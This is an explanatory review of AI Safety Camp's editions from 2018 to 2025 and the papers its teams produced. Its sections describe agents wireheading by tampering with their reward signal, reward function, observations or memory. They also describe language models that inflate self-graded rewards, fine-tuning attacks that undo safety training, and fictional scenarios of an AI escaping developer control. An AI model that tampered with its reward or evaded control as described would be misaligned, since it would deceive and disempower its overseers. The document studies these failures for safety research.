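# Research outputs of AI Safety Camp teams, 2018 to 2025

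## The camp, its editions and the list of what teams produced

AI Safety Camp (AISC) is a programme in which small teams spend a few weeks or months on one project meant to reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Many participants are new to the field and fit the work around a job or a degree. Volunteers started the camp in 2018, and ten editions had run by April 2025, with about 134 teams in total according to AISC's statistics. The teams mostly wrote papers, forum posts and software, though one drafted text for legal standards and another handed out flyers. In a fundraising appeal for its eleventh edition, AISC described itself as "primarily a learning-by-doing training program".

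### From ten-day retreats to projects with a lead

The idea for AI Safety Camp came from Linda Linsefors, who in late 2017 was looking for other AI safety researchers to work with. At a London conference of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good, she proposed renting a venue and inviting people to attempt research together. *The first AI Safety Camp & onwards* (2018), by Linsefors and her co-organiser Remmelt Ellen, describes how a handful of near-strangers formed an organising team within a week. The team had booked a 12-person apartment in Gran Canaria for a small pilot, but took a whole hostel instead after 32 people applied.

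Participants proposed the topics and sorted themselves into five teams around the most popular ones. After about six weeks of online preparation, they spent ten days together, presenting their ideas on the fourth day and their results on the last. The camp had no teachers. Teams could write to senior researchers for advice, but many of the researchers answered slowly. The organisers' first listed goal was to get people started on "concrete research work intended to lead to published papers".

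The retreats near Prague and in Ávila kept this form. AISC4 was to meet in Toronto in May 2020, but the organisers moved it online, still as a ten-day event. From AISC5 they extended the programme to several months of part-time work over video calls. Operating costs fell from €579 per participant in Gran Canaria to $67 at AISC6, and applications rose from 39 to 229 in one year. The exception was AISC7, an invitation-only retreat for eleven people that cost about $2,000 per person.

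Participants chose the topics at first, and mentors chose them at AISC6. Since AISC8 the organisers have put out an open call for research leads, who each propose a project, pick a team and guide it. AI Safety Camp said it made this change because the programme no longer competes with others for the scarce time of established mentors, and because leads usually know whom they want to work with. The drawback is that a lead may be only a little more experienced than the team, since completing an AI safety programme, including an earlier AISC, is enough to qualify.

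AI Safety Camp's call for its early 2026 edition describes how a project now runs. Would-be leads submitted proposals by late September, received comments and at least one call with an organiser, and had three weeks to revise. The organisers judged only the revised version, asking how success would make the world safer, whether a remote team could do the work in three months, and whether the lead had the skill and time for it. They turned down anything they thought would advance AI capabilities more than safety. In late October they posted the accepted proposals, and by December each lead had interviewed applicants and chosen a team. The teams then met weekly from January to April and presented their results at an online conference. Papers and posts often come later, and some teams publish neither. After AISC9, which two organisers ran for 159 participants, AI Safety Camp wrote that giving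 feedback on every proposal is the main bottleneck.

### What the teams worked on

Much of the early work concerned reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function defines success by assigning a number to each situation. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. Researchers often study both in a gridworld, a small test environment where the agent moves between square cells.

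According to AI Safety Camp's summaries of AISC5, one team built a gridworld with cliffs around the edge. An agent that steps over the edge gets zero reward forever, so it can't usefully learn about cliffs by falling off one. The team gave its agent a safe mentor to consult and made it pessimistic. The agent kept a distribution of estimates of each action's total reward and rated the action by a value from the lower half, whereas an ordinary agent of this type uses the average. This lowers the rating of unfamiliar actions. In the team's runs, the agent gradually stopped asking for help, outperformed the mentor (which chose at random among safe moves) and never fell.

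The table gives each edition with a few of its outputs. Participant numbers from AISC8 onwards leave out the research leads.

| Edition | Dates | Place or format | Teams | Participants | Some outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISC1 | 12–22 April 2018 | Gran Canaria | 5 | 20 | *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*; software on side effects in gridworlds |
| AISC2 | 4–14 October 2018 | Near Prague | 10 | 27 | *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process*; *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* |
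| AISC3 | 26 April–5 May 2019 | Ávila (Madrid in the statistics) | 9 | 28 | *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* |
| AISC4 | 1–10 May 2020 | Online | 6 | 24 | *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*; posts on goal-directedness |
| AISC5 | January–May 2021 | Online, part-time | 12 (6 in the summaries) | 22 | *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* |
| AISC6 | January–June 2022 | Online, part-time | 13 | 45 | *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target*; a tabletop game about an AI takeover |
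| AISC7 | 9–18 October 2022 | Near Prague, by invitation | 3 | 11 | Essays arguing that human-level AI cannot be made safe |
| AISC8 | January–June 2023 | Online, research leads | 16 (14 in the summaries) | 65 | *Agentic Mess*; *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* |
| AISC9 | January–April 2024 | Online, research leads | 29 | 122 | *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*; a post on lobbying the US Congress |
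| AISC10 | January–April 2025 | Online, research leads | 31 | 156 | A paper on punctuation in language models; *Building the Pause Button* |

Some of this work falls outside machine learning. Brandon Perry and Risto Uuk, who encountered the governance question at AISC2, argued in their 2019 paper that researchers were asking which AI policies states should adopt while neglecting the prior question of which policies politics and administration would allow. At AISC4, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett surveyed researchers on the ways AI might bring about an existential catastrophe. They shared the full results with colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and elsewhere but did not publish them widely because they feared bad publicity, so outsiders can check only part of the work.

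Marius Hobbhahn and Eric Landgrebe of AISC6 surveyed about a thousand people in the United States on contested moral issues such as abortion, and on procedures by which a society might settle them. Respondents disagreed on the issues but viewed procedures such as democracy or a debate between well-meaning experts favourably. Hobbhahn and Landgrebe took this as a reason to align AI systems with such procedures rather than with a fixed set of values. However, people who approve of a procedure in a questionnaire may like it less once it has gone against them. A workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, accepted the paper.

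The AISC8 failure stories are fiction written to help with planning. According to AI Safety Camp's round-up of that edition, Karl von Wendt's team mapped ways an AI could become uncontrollable and wrote up two of them. In *Agentic Mess*, open-source developers connect a language model to scripts that let it act on its own, and it improves itself until they lose control of it. In *A Friendly Face*, a company releases a popular assistant over the warnings of its own safety team, and its managers become figureheads because the assistant makes better decisions than they do. The stories help readers picture how such events could unfold, but they aren't evidence of how likely those events are.

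Another AISC8 team trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to solve mazes. Its twelve authors found that they could reconstruct the entire maze from the network's internal state at a single point in the input, using only a linear readout, so the network contained something like a map. The paper takes only first steps on the harder question of whether the network uses that map to solve the maze.

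By AISC10 the projects varied very widely. AI Safety Camp's outputs post for that edition describes 27 projects, four fewer than the number of teams in the statistics. Five are in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a trained model. One of these teams found that GPT-2, an early language model, relies heavily on punctuation marks in several layers, a DeepSeek model does so in only one, and Google's Gemma does not do so at all. Four projects aimed to stop or pause AI development. The members of one handed out flyers in San Francisco several days a week for three months and, by their own account, talked to thousands of people. A project on trust between agents was largely a lecture course by the researcher Abram Demski, and two of his students became co-authors of his paper. AI Safety Camp's website lists 27 public projects for the eleventh edition, in early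 2026.

### Counting the outputs

The organisers keep a public spreadsheet of outputs and ask people to add to it. A copy from November 2025 stops at AISC9 and has 84 rows: 58 blog posts, 15 papers and 11 pieces of software. The editions from AISC1 to AISC9 have 3, 9, 4, 5, 8, 17, 2, 14 and 22 rows respectively. The programme did grow over this period, but the number of rows is a poor measure of that growth.

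*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* appears twice in the list, and two other entries labelled as papers are drafts, one on annotating behaviour and one on documenting training data. That leaves 12 papers, two of which were still under review when they were entered. The only journal article under AISC7, on agents that balance several objectives, comes from a team that formed at AISC5 and was already planning in 2021 to submit to that journal.

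The entries for posts are less consistent. Five AISC9 rows contain only a note such as "drafting" or an invitation to subscribe, with no result. Four AISC6 rows come from one three-person subteam on modularity in neural networks, and one AISC9 row combines eight pieces of work by members of an interpretability team. One AISC5 entry listed as a blog post is a YouTube video by Robert Miles, who was not on the team, about the goal misgeneralization project.

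Some entries also owe little to the camp, according to the comments beside them. Justin Shovelain attributed about a quarter of the work on one AISC1 post to the camp. Adam Shimi was working on goal-directedness before he applied to AISC4, and Ellen thought he would probably have written about as many posts without it.

The list omits other work, including that of the AISC8 team that drafted text for safety standards under the European Union's AI Act. Yet that project later raised about $594,000, more than two fifths of all the grant money the organisers trace to camp projects.

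Counting teams instead of rows avoids some of these problems. Eight of the ten AISC2 teams have at least one entry, compared with four of the nine at AISC3. At AISC9, 11 of the 29 teams have at least one output listed, counting drafts. These figures are minimums, because filling in the spreadsheet is optional and the latest teams had the least time to finish.

### The dispute over papers

In January 2024 the organisers were starting AISC9 but had no money for another edition, so they appealed for donations on an online forum. One researcher objected that all but two of the papers on the fundraising page dated from 2021 or earlier. One of the newer two had appeared in what the researcher called a second-tier journal, and the other at a workshop. The researcher thought this was a poor rate for an edition of about 50 people, and suspected that a once good programme had fallen behind newer competitors.

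A participant from AISC6 replied that the page listed only eight papers since 2018, so the rate had hardly dropped, and that the number of papers does not reflect how well the programme works. Linsefors added that most of the value lies in what participants learn and that the page left out everything alumni had published after the camp. Ellen said that the organisers had never optimised for papers but "some came out anyway". That fits the later editions better than the first, whose organisers had made published papers their top goal.

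The spreadsheet, which has nearly two more years of entries, partly supports the critic. Excluding drafts and the duplicate, the first three editions produced four papers from 24 teams. The next five also produced four, but from between 42 and 50 teams, depending on the count used. AISC9 then produced four from 29 teams, and one more would have put it ahead of the first three editions in papers per team. The decline was therefore temporary, but the numbers are small enough that one productive team could change the pattern. Papers also appear late. The Newcomblike paper, begun in Gran Canaria in 2018, did not reach NeurIPS until 2021.

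The critic estimated that an AISC8 post on soft optimization (designing agents that don't pursue a goal as hard as they can) had taken 24 person-weeks, and thought it had too little substance for that much work. A team member put the figure at 12 to 15 person-weeks, and said the work was done by beginners who spent about ten hours a week on it, much of that learning the subject.

A grant evaluator in the same thread had a different reason for doubt. The evaluator had looked at each research lead for the 2023 edition, thought them markedly weaker than those of earlier years, and recommended against funding. The critic would have preferred to measure the research that recent alumni went on to do. Linsefors thought this was not a bad idea but would be a lot more work. The assessment that the organisers had commissioned from the consultancy Arb Research relied heavily on the number of new researchers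 instead.

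## Papers from the in-person camps of 2018 and 2019

Of the four papers from the first three editions, Perry and Uuk's is about governance and the other three are about reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning researchers usually model a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probabilities of moving between states, and the rewards. In doing so, they assume that the world responds only to the agent's actions, that the agent observes the true reward, and that it can't tamper with the mechanism that produces the reward. Each of the three teams dropped one of these assumptions.

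### Newcomblike environments

An environment is Newcomblike if outcomes depend directly on the agent's policy as well as on the action it takes. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, give the example of a self-driving car. If one car drove carefully on randomly chosen days, other drivers wouldn't know which days, and the drop in accidents would probably outweigh the lost time. But if a whole fleet always drove carefully, other drivers would learn this and start cutting the cars off, which would remove some of the benefit of careful driving.

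The name comes from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Someone who can predict the agent's policy put the million in the opaque box only if he expected the agent to take that box alone. Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever the opaque box holds, but agents that take both find the opaque box empty.

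The paper analyses a version with smaller payoffs. If the agent takes only the opaque box with probability p, that choice earns 10p on average and taking both boxes earns 10p + 5, so taking both is better by 5 whatever p is. But the agent's policy earns 5 + 5p on average, which is highest when the agent always takes only the opaque box. It then earns 10, twice as much as an agent that always takes both.

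The main result is about value-based agents, which estimate how much reward each action brings and come to choose the action with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues proved that if such an agent settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every action the agent takes under it is the best one available, given that the agent follows that policy. Otherwise the agent would eventually estimate a higher reward for another action and switch. The proof requires the estimates to become accurate, which standard methods achieve if the agent keeps exploring and the environment responds smoothly to small changes in policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes, so an agent that settles on a policy earns 5 when it could have earned 10.

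Some agents never settle on a policy. In a problem called Death in Damascus, Death predicts the agent's policy and waits in the city where he expects to find it, so the agent does best by picking one of two cities with a fair coin toss. An agent that nearly always takes the action it currently rates highest can't do this, and it keeps switching between the cities. The authors also constructed a three-action problem in which even agents that become less random only gradually fail to settle. They studied simple agents, mostly in problems with a single state, and expected most real settings to be only partly Newcomblike. The paper shows one way standard methods can fail but doesn't estimate how often they would.

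The paper appeared at NeurIPS more than three years after the retreat, and the team thanked the camp and the Foundational Research Institute for their support.

### Spiky reward corruption

Reward corruption is a difference between the reward an agent observes and the true reward. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a faulty sensor that reports the maximum reward in a place where the true reward is small. An agent that maximizes observed reward will go to that place. The paper also proves that agents can't solve such problems in general without extra assumptions.

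A team from AISC2 proposed one such set of assumptions. Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, supposed that true reward changes smoothly between nearby states, while corrupted reward jumps. Write R(x) for the true reward in state x and d(x, y) for the distance between states x and y. The smoothness condition is

|R(x) − R(y)| ≤ d(x, y)

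The agent can't see R, but it can check whether the rewards it observes satisfy the condition. If two states break it, at least one of them is corrupt. To tell which, the team assumed that every corrupt state clashes with the clean states more than any clean state clashes with all the states together. The clashes can be measured by counting them or by adding up the amounts by which they exceed the limit. The detection algorithm then works as follows:

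1. Measure how badly each state clashes with all the others, and sort the states from worst to best.
2. Take the first state in the list and measure its clashes again, this time only against states not yet marked as corrupt.
3. If any clash remains, mark the state as corrupt and repeat step 2 with the next state.
4. Stop at the first state with no clashes left.

The team tested the method on a gridworld called Corners. The agent starts at the bottom right, the goal is at the top left, and the distance between two cells is the number of horizontal and vertical steps between them.

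| Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 10 (goal) | 9 | 8 | 7 | shows 11, true value 6 |
| Second row | 9 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Third row | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Fourth row | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Bottom row | shows 11, true value 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | start |

The top right cell shows 11 and the cell to its left is worth 7. The gap is 4 but the distance is only 1, so the pair breaks the condition. Each of the two corrupt corners clashes with eight cells, and no clean cell clashes with more than two. The algorithm therefore starts with the corners and marks both. No clashes remain after that, so it stops.

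The agent then replaces the false 11 with a lower bound on the cell's true reward. The smoothness condition implies that a cell's true reward can't be lower than the reward of any clean cell minus the distance to it, so the agent uses the highest of these values. For the top right corner, the neighbour gives 7 − 1 = 6 and no other cell gives more. The agent therefore trains on 6, which is the true reward, instead of 11.

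Mancuso and colleagues trained their agents with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO. The agent trained on the observed rewards went straight to a corrupt corner and collected an observed total of 73, but its true total was 48. The agent that used the lower bounds reached a true total of 64, the same as an agent trained on the true rewards, but it needed 57,000 episodes, 1.81 times as many.

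In a second grid, OnTheWay, two more corrupt cells lie between the start and the goal, and the best route has to cross one of them. The totals were again 64 and 48, and the method took 2.08 times as many episodes, though the authors warn that these counts are noisy. The paper's map of the grid also seems to contain an error. It gives the two extra cells a true value of 6, which would break the smoothness condition because both are next to a 9. A value of 8 would satisfy the condition and fit the reported total.

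The guarantees rest on strong assumptions. The proof that the agent learns the best policy assumes that at least one best policy avoids every corrupt state. OnTheWay is designed to break this assumption, but the method still works there because the best route stays the best after the replacement. The basic algorithm also needs a list of all the states. A version that checks one run at a time does not need the list, but it works only if the corrupt states stand out within every run the agent might make, which the authors call a much stronger assumption.

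The distance measure is probably the biggest obstacle outside a gridworld, because someone has to supply it by hand. It has to match the scale of the rewards, so doubling every reward means doubling every distance. Counting steps works in Corners because the true reward never changes by more than one per step. Choosing a suitable distance for a robot that sees through a camera would require already knowing how fast the true reward can change between scenes. The paper suggests learning the distance from data in future work.

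The method also works only if the corruption is uneven. If an agent could set the reward to the maximum everywhere, the observed rewards would be perfectly smooth and the algorithm would detect no corruption. An AISC3 team studied agents that can do this.

### Wireheading

Wireheading means getting high reward by tampering with the machinery that produces it instead of doing the task. The word comes from experiments in which researchers put electrodes into rodents' brains to stimulate reward directly. In *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) set out to list the ways an artificial agent could wirehead. They state that they did the major work at the third camp, in Ávila. The paper is dated 21 June 2019, about seven weeks after the camp ended.

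Theories of reinforcement learning usually place the agent outside its environment. For example, AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, receives observations and rewards but can't alter the process that produces them. A real machine is part of the world it acts on. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) examines the problems this causes, such as how an agent should reason about a world that contains it. Majha and colleagues found it too confusing to start with a fully embedded agent, so they moved AIXI's parts into the environment a few at a time. At each stage they drew a diagram of causes and effects to see what the agent could tamper with and whether it would gain from doing so.

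| Part | Tampering | When it pays | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | Replace each reward with the maximum | Whenever the agent can reach the part | Already in AIXIjs |
| Reward function | Make every state count as the best one | Whenever the agent can reach the part | New |
| Observation | Replace what the agent sees with the most rewarding sight | If reward depends on observations | New |
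| Observation function | Change the sensors so that every state produces that sight | If reward depends on observations | New |
| Belief | Overwrite the stored belief with the most rewarding one | If reward depends on beliefs | None |
| Belief update | Make all evidence support that belief | If reward depends on beliefs | None |

Suppose a cleaning robot loses reward for every bit of dirt it sees. It can avoid the loss by closing its eyes. One proposed remedy is to base the reward on what the robot believes about the room, since closing its eyes gives it no reason to believe the dirt has gone. But if the robot stores its beliefs in memory that it can edit, it can record there that the room is clean. Majha and colleagues were unsure whether a robot that updated its beliefs by exact probability theory would still have an incentive to edit its memory this way.

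Some of the six may amount to the same behaviour. *REALab*, a DeepMind paper on tampering (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), argues that changing a reward function is the same as changing its output at every step, provided the agent observes the same rewards. The list is still useful to a designer, who has to protect each part separately.

The demonstrations use AIXIjs, a browser simulation of agents that approximate AIXI. The grids ranged from 7 to 20 cells a side. The agent was given the layout but not the location of the cell that dispensed reward, and it received a small penalty for moving and a large one for hitting a wall. John Aslanides's *AIXIjs* (2017) had included a special tile that lets the agent replace every later reward with the largest number the program can handle, about 10^16. The camp team added three variants, for the reward function, the observation and the observation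 function.

Majha and colleagues report that agents which planned far enough ahead wireheaded consistently, while weaker ones sometimes missed the opportunity. They give no success rates or number of runs, so readers can't tell how far ahead an agent must plan to wirehead consistently. The outcome was also largely predetermined, because the tile offered far more reward than the task. Kumar and colleagues, who cite both workshop papers, wanted tampering to arise from the simulation's ordinary physics instead of a special rule. In their environment, the difference in position between two blocks encodes the reward, and the agent can push the blocks. When the blocks were too far from the objects the agent had to collect, it didn't explore enough to discover that it could tamper.

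In later experiments, Africa and Ting (2025) trained two small language models that graded their own answers (*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*). When the grades served as the reward, the models controlled their own reward signal, in the camp paper's terms. Under this setup, one model's reward for writing summaries rose to about 0.95 out of 1, while the measured quality of the summaries stayed near 0.05. Its summaries scored about 0.20 when an outside measure set the reward.

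Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, gave agents artificial needs and rewarded them for relieving those needs as well as for finding a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal. Training succeeded in 71 of 80 runs when the agents could not tamper with their needs, but in only 2 of 80 when they had an action that reset those needs directly. Yet an agent that failed the task could earn at most 0.75 in total, and on each of 200 layouts Metoyer found a route that solved the task and earned more. With a penalty of 0.1 for each use of the reset action, training succeeded in every run.

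The camp team, Majha and colleagues, focused on cases where wireheading is the rational choice, and their diagrams show what an agent stands to gain. Metoyer's agents abandoned the task even though completing it would have earned them more reward, so analyzing incentives alone would not have revealed the failure.

### A definition and a conjecture

Majha and colleagues also wanted a definition of wireheading that would apply to any kind of agent, so they based it on policies and left out how the agent represents reward internally. For a given environment, they compare the set of policies for an agent that can affect only the outside world with the set for an agent that can also affect its own parts. The second agent is wirehead-vulnerable if the two sets differ, and strongly wirehead-vulnerable if they have no policy in common. The relevant condition must hold in every environment except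 those they call simple, in which one of the sets contains every possible policy.

The authors had two doubts about this. An agent that improved its own sensors to collect better data would count as wireheading, although its designers might welcome the change. The authors also didn't know how to reliably distinguish the ordinary form of vulnerability from the strong form. The definition is also unclear about whether the sets contain the policies an agent could follow or the ones it would choose. If they contain the policies it could follow, an agent that could tamper but had nothing to gain from it would still count as vulnerable.

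Majha and colleagues conjectured that wireheading and specification gaming are the only two kinds of misalignment, meaning any divergence between an agent's goals and its designers' goals. In specification gaming, the agent exploits a flaw in the reward function as written, without tampering with its own machinery. In a well-known example, an agent in a boat-racing game circled one spot to collect rewards repeatedly and never finished the race. The reasoning behind the conjecture is that when people fix a reward function in advance, misalignment arises only if they wrote the wrong function or the agent interferes with how it works.

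The team offered no proof of this claim, and there was already reason to doubt it. The team had built on the work of Everitt and Hutter, whose 2018 paper *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* listed distributional shift (a change in the situations an agent meets) alongside wireheading and badly specified rewards. An AISC5 team later trained agents that were a counterexample to the claim.

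At the AISafety workshop in Macao in August 2019, the spiky corruption paper was in the session on reinforcement learning safety and the wireheading paper was among the posters, according to dblp's record of the event, *AISafety@IJCAI 2019*. That same month, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) published *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, a longer treatment of wireheading that also used causal diagrams. Metoyer cites both works but takes the term for the reset action, "reward-function-input tampering", from the longer one.

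## Papers from the online camps: goal misgeneralization and language models

An AISC5 team found a counterexample to the conjecture of Majha and colleagues in simple video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on correct reward functions and gave them no way to tamper with the reward, but the agents still pursued the wrong goal. The team released a preprint in 2021, and the paper appeared the next year at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

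### Competent agents with the wrong goal

An agent in an unfamiliar setting may lose its skills and get stuck or walk into obstacles. Alternatively, it may show goal misgeneralization, keeping its skills but pursuing a goal other than the one its designers rewarded. Langosco and colleagues consider this potentially more dangerous than a loss of skills, which can cause accidents, because a competent agent can steer towards outcomes as bad as its abilities allow.

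Their main experiment used CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward. The team trained the agent on 100,000 automatically generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Running right had always led to the coin in training, so the reward did not distinguish between getting the coin and reaching the end of the level.

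When the team placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the failure became much rarer, and more randomizing helped further. Even the agent trained only with coins at the end of a level missed slightly fewer of them than an agent that ignored coins would have, so the coin had some influence on its behavior. The remedy worked because the team knew they had tied the coin to the end of the level, whereas designers of a more complex system may not know what to vary.

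In a maze game, the agent learned to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner during training. When the team then moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. It did this even when the cheese's position had varied within a small area around the corner during training, and stopped only when that area was quite large.

In another maze, the team trained the agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so it could not rely on location. When later given a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, the agent chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem). This is harder to call a mistake, because nothing in training showed whether the colour or the shape mattered. The team counts it as goal misgeneralization only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines.

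In the last game, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests, yet the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the screen displays in a corner.

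The team also examined the two parts of the CoinRun agent, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward to guide the actor's training. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin had no discernible effect on them. The team then made the end wall passable. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, so an actor that sought the highest estimate would have stopped there, but this one went through every time it reached the wall (n = 114). It had learned to move right, even though the critic assigned the most value to being at the wall. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent could therefore go wrong even if its critic had learned the true value of each situation.

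### Why this contradicts the conjecture

Majha and colleagues had conjectured that all misalignment is either wireheading or specification gaming. The CoinRun agent does not tamper with the process that produces its reward, so it isn't wireheading. Specification gaming earns a high score, but this agent runs past the coin and scores poorly, so it isn't gaming the specification either.

The reasoning behind the conjecture leaves out training. A reward function can be right about every situation even though the training levels don't distinguish the goal it rewards from other goals. Choosing such levels is a design mistake, but it is neither a wrong reward function nor tampering. The conjecture is more plausible for AIXI, the ideal agent that Majha and colleagues started from, because AIXI maximizes expected reward by definition, while a trained network has only the tendencies its training produced.

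According to Langosco and colleagues, goal misgeneralization requires training varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, and a substitute goal that correlates with the intended one during training but not later. They expect both conditions to be common in real tasks. Whether the agent then learns the substitute depends on which goal is easier to learn, for example because it involves simpler features or gives more frequent feedback. They compare this with evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but produced people who care more about food and love than about having as many descendants as possible.

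### Defining a goal, and the limits of the evidence

A precise definition of the failure has to specify when an agent is pursuing a goal at all. The authors compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

Here p_agt is the probability of the path if the agent is pursuing some goal R, and p_dev is the probability of the path if the agent is a device following a fixed rule d from observations to actions. The η terms are the prior weights of the goals and rules. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new setting and p_agt is on average higher than p_dev.

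The team tested this definition in a 20-by-20 gridworld. The calculated probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for paths that led straight to the goal's old location and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorized route. However, the team scripted these paths instead of taking them from trained agents, so the test only shows that the definition can separate clear cases. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and for the video games the team inferred the goals from behaviour, acknowledging that other goals might fit it too.

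"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" does not claim to have found an inner optimizer, which is a process inside the network that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective. An agent can run to the right without planning. The games show that an agent can learn the wrong goal even when the reward function is correct, but they provide little evidence about how often this happens in larger systems or whether such systems would hide it.

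### Who did the work

The paper thanks the camp's organizers for bringing its authors together and lists AI Safety Camp and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy as funders. According to its contribution statement, Jack Koch and Lauro Langosco independently proposed demonstrating the failure, and Lee Sharkey conceived the CoinRun experiment. The three trained the agent with Jacob Pfau. James Le was also on the camp team but is not an author.

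David Krueger of the University of Cambridge joined after the preprint. He proposed the formal definition and the experiment that varied the area around the cheese, and he made major contributions to the writing. Laurent Orseau of DeepMind ran the gridworld test after the ICML deadline for adding authors. Rohin Shah, also from outside the team, suggested the term "goal misgeneralization" to replace the preprint's "objective robustness failure".

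The camp therefore deserves more credit for the CoinRun demonstration than for the theory around it. Among the paper's other experiments, Evan Hubinger had proposed the maze with the fixed cheese in 2020, and another forum author, Barnett, had suggested the keys and chests in 2019. Someone else might have run similar tests before long, but the paper describes its own as the first empirical demonstrations.

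### Making a language model hard to retrain for harm

Later teams worked more on language models. An AISC9 team studied what happens after a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on chosen examples, and doing this with harmful answers can quickly undo its safety training. In *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) set out four conditions a successful defence would have to meet. It should make the attack require more training than the attacker can carry out, leave the model's normal abilities intact, work against harmful examples the defender has not seen, and still allow harmless fine-tuning.

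The team's second paper, *Representation Noising* (2024), proposes a defence that the developer applies before release. Earlier research suggested that ordinary safety training leaves harmful information inside the model and merely routes around it. The team tried to remove this information by training the model to minimize

L = ℓ_stability + α·ℓ_noise − β·ℓ_ascent

The first term is the model's error on harmless text, which should stay low. The second measures how far the model's internal activity on harmful text differs from random noise. The third is the model's error in predicting harmful answers, and the minus sign means training increases this error. The constants α and β set the balance between the terms.

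The team tested the defence on Llama 2, a chat model with 7 billion parameters (weights). They attacked the model with up to 10,000 harmful questions and answers, and an automatic classifier scored how harmful its replies were. The table gives the scores for the mildest and strongest attacks in the main test.

| Defence | Before attack | 1,000 examples, low learning rate | 10,000 examples, high learning rate |
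|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Additional safety training | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| The method without the noise term | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.77 |
| Representation noising | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

On seven standard tests, the defended model scored at most 0.02 below the original, and it learned five harmless tasks just as well. The noise term seems to work because it changes the whole network. Without the term, the changes were mostly in the last layers. When the team applied the full method but kept the earliest layers fixed, the protection disappeared.

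The protection is narrower than these scores suggest. It held against types of harm that the team had left out of the defence training, but those examples came from the same dataset. A different set of harmful questions could break it, as could higher learning rates with more data, and an attacker can try many settings. Harmless fine-tuning on one task also weakened the defence slightly, raising the score after a mild attack from 0.08 to 0.27. The paper first circulated as *Representation noising effectively prevents harmful fine-tuning on LLMs*, but its more modest final title calls the method "a defence mechanism". The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) groups it with methods that try to eliminate harmful information instead of only keeping the model's outputs safe.

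The paper's acknowledgements list Canadian funders and the German research ministry but not the camp, so the paper doesn't show what the camp contributed.

### Do larger models update their beliefs more consistently?

An AISC10 team asked whether larger language models respond to evidence more as probability theory requires. According to Bayes' theorem, the odds between two possibilities after seeing some evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is under one possibility than under the other. In logarithms, the change in the odds should equal the likelihood ratio:

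log(odds after) − log(odds before) = log(likelihood ratio)

In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) measured both sides of this equation from the probabilities that models assign to text. In one example, a speaker's favourite author is either Jane Austen or William Shakespeare, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers reading "social observers". The team recorded the probability the model assigned to each name before and after the evidence, and to the evidence after each name. They used a separate instance of the model for each measurement. Their Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the changes the theorem predicts and the changes they observed, over 6,460 such comparisons in ten categories. GPT-4o wrote the examples.

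The coefficient was positive for every model in the five families the team tested. It ranged from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model about a hundred times larger. Across all models, it correlated strongly with the logarithm of the number of parameters (r = 0.906). It also rose significantly with scores on four of six standard benchmarks. It showed no significant trend during training, which the team could check in only one family.

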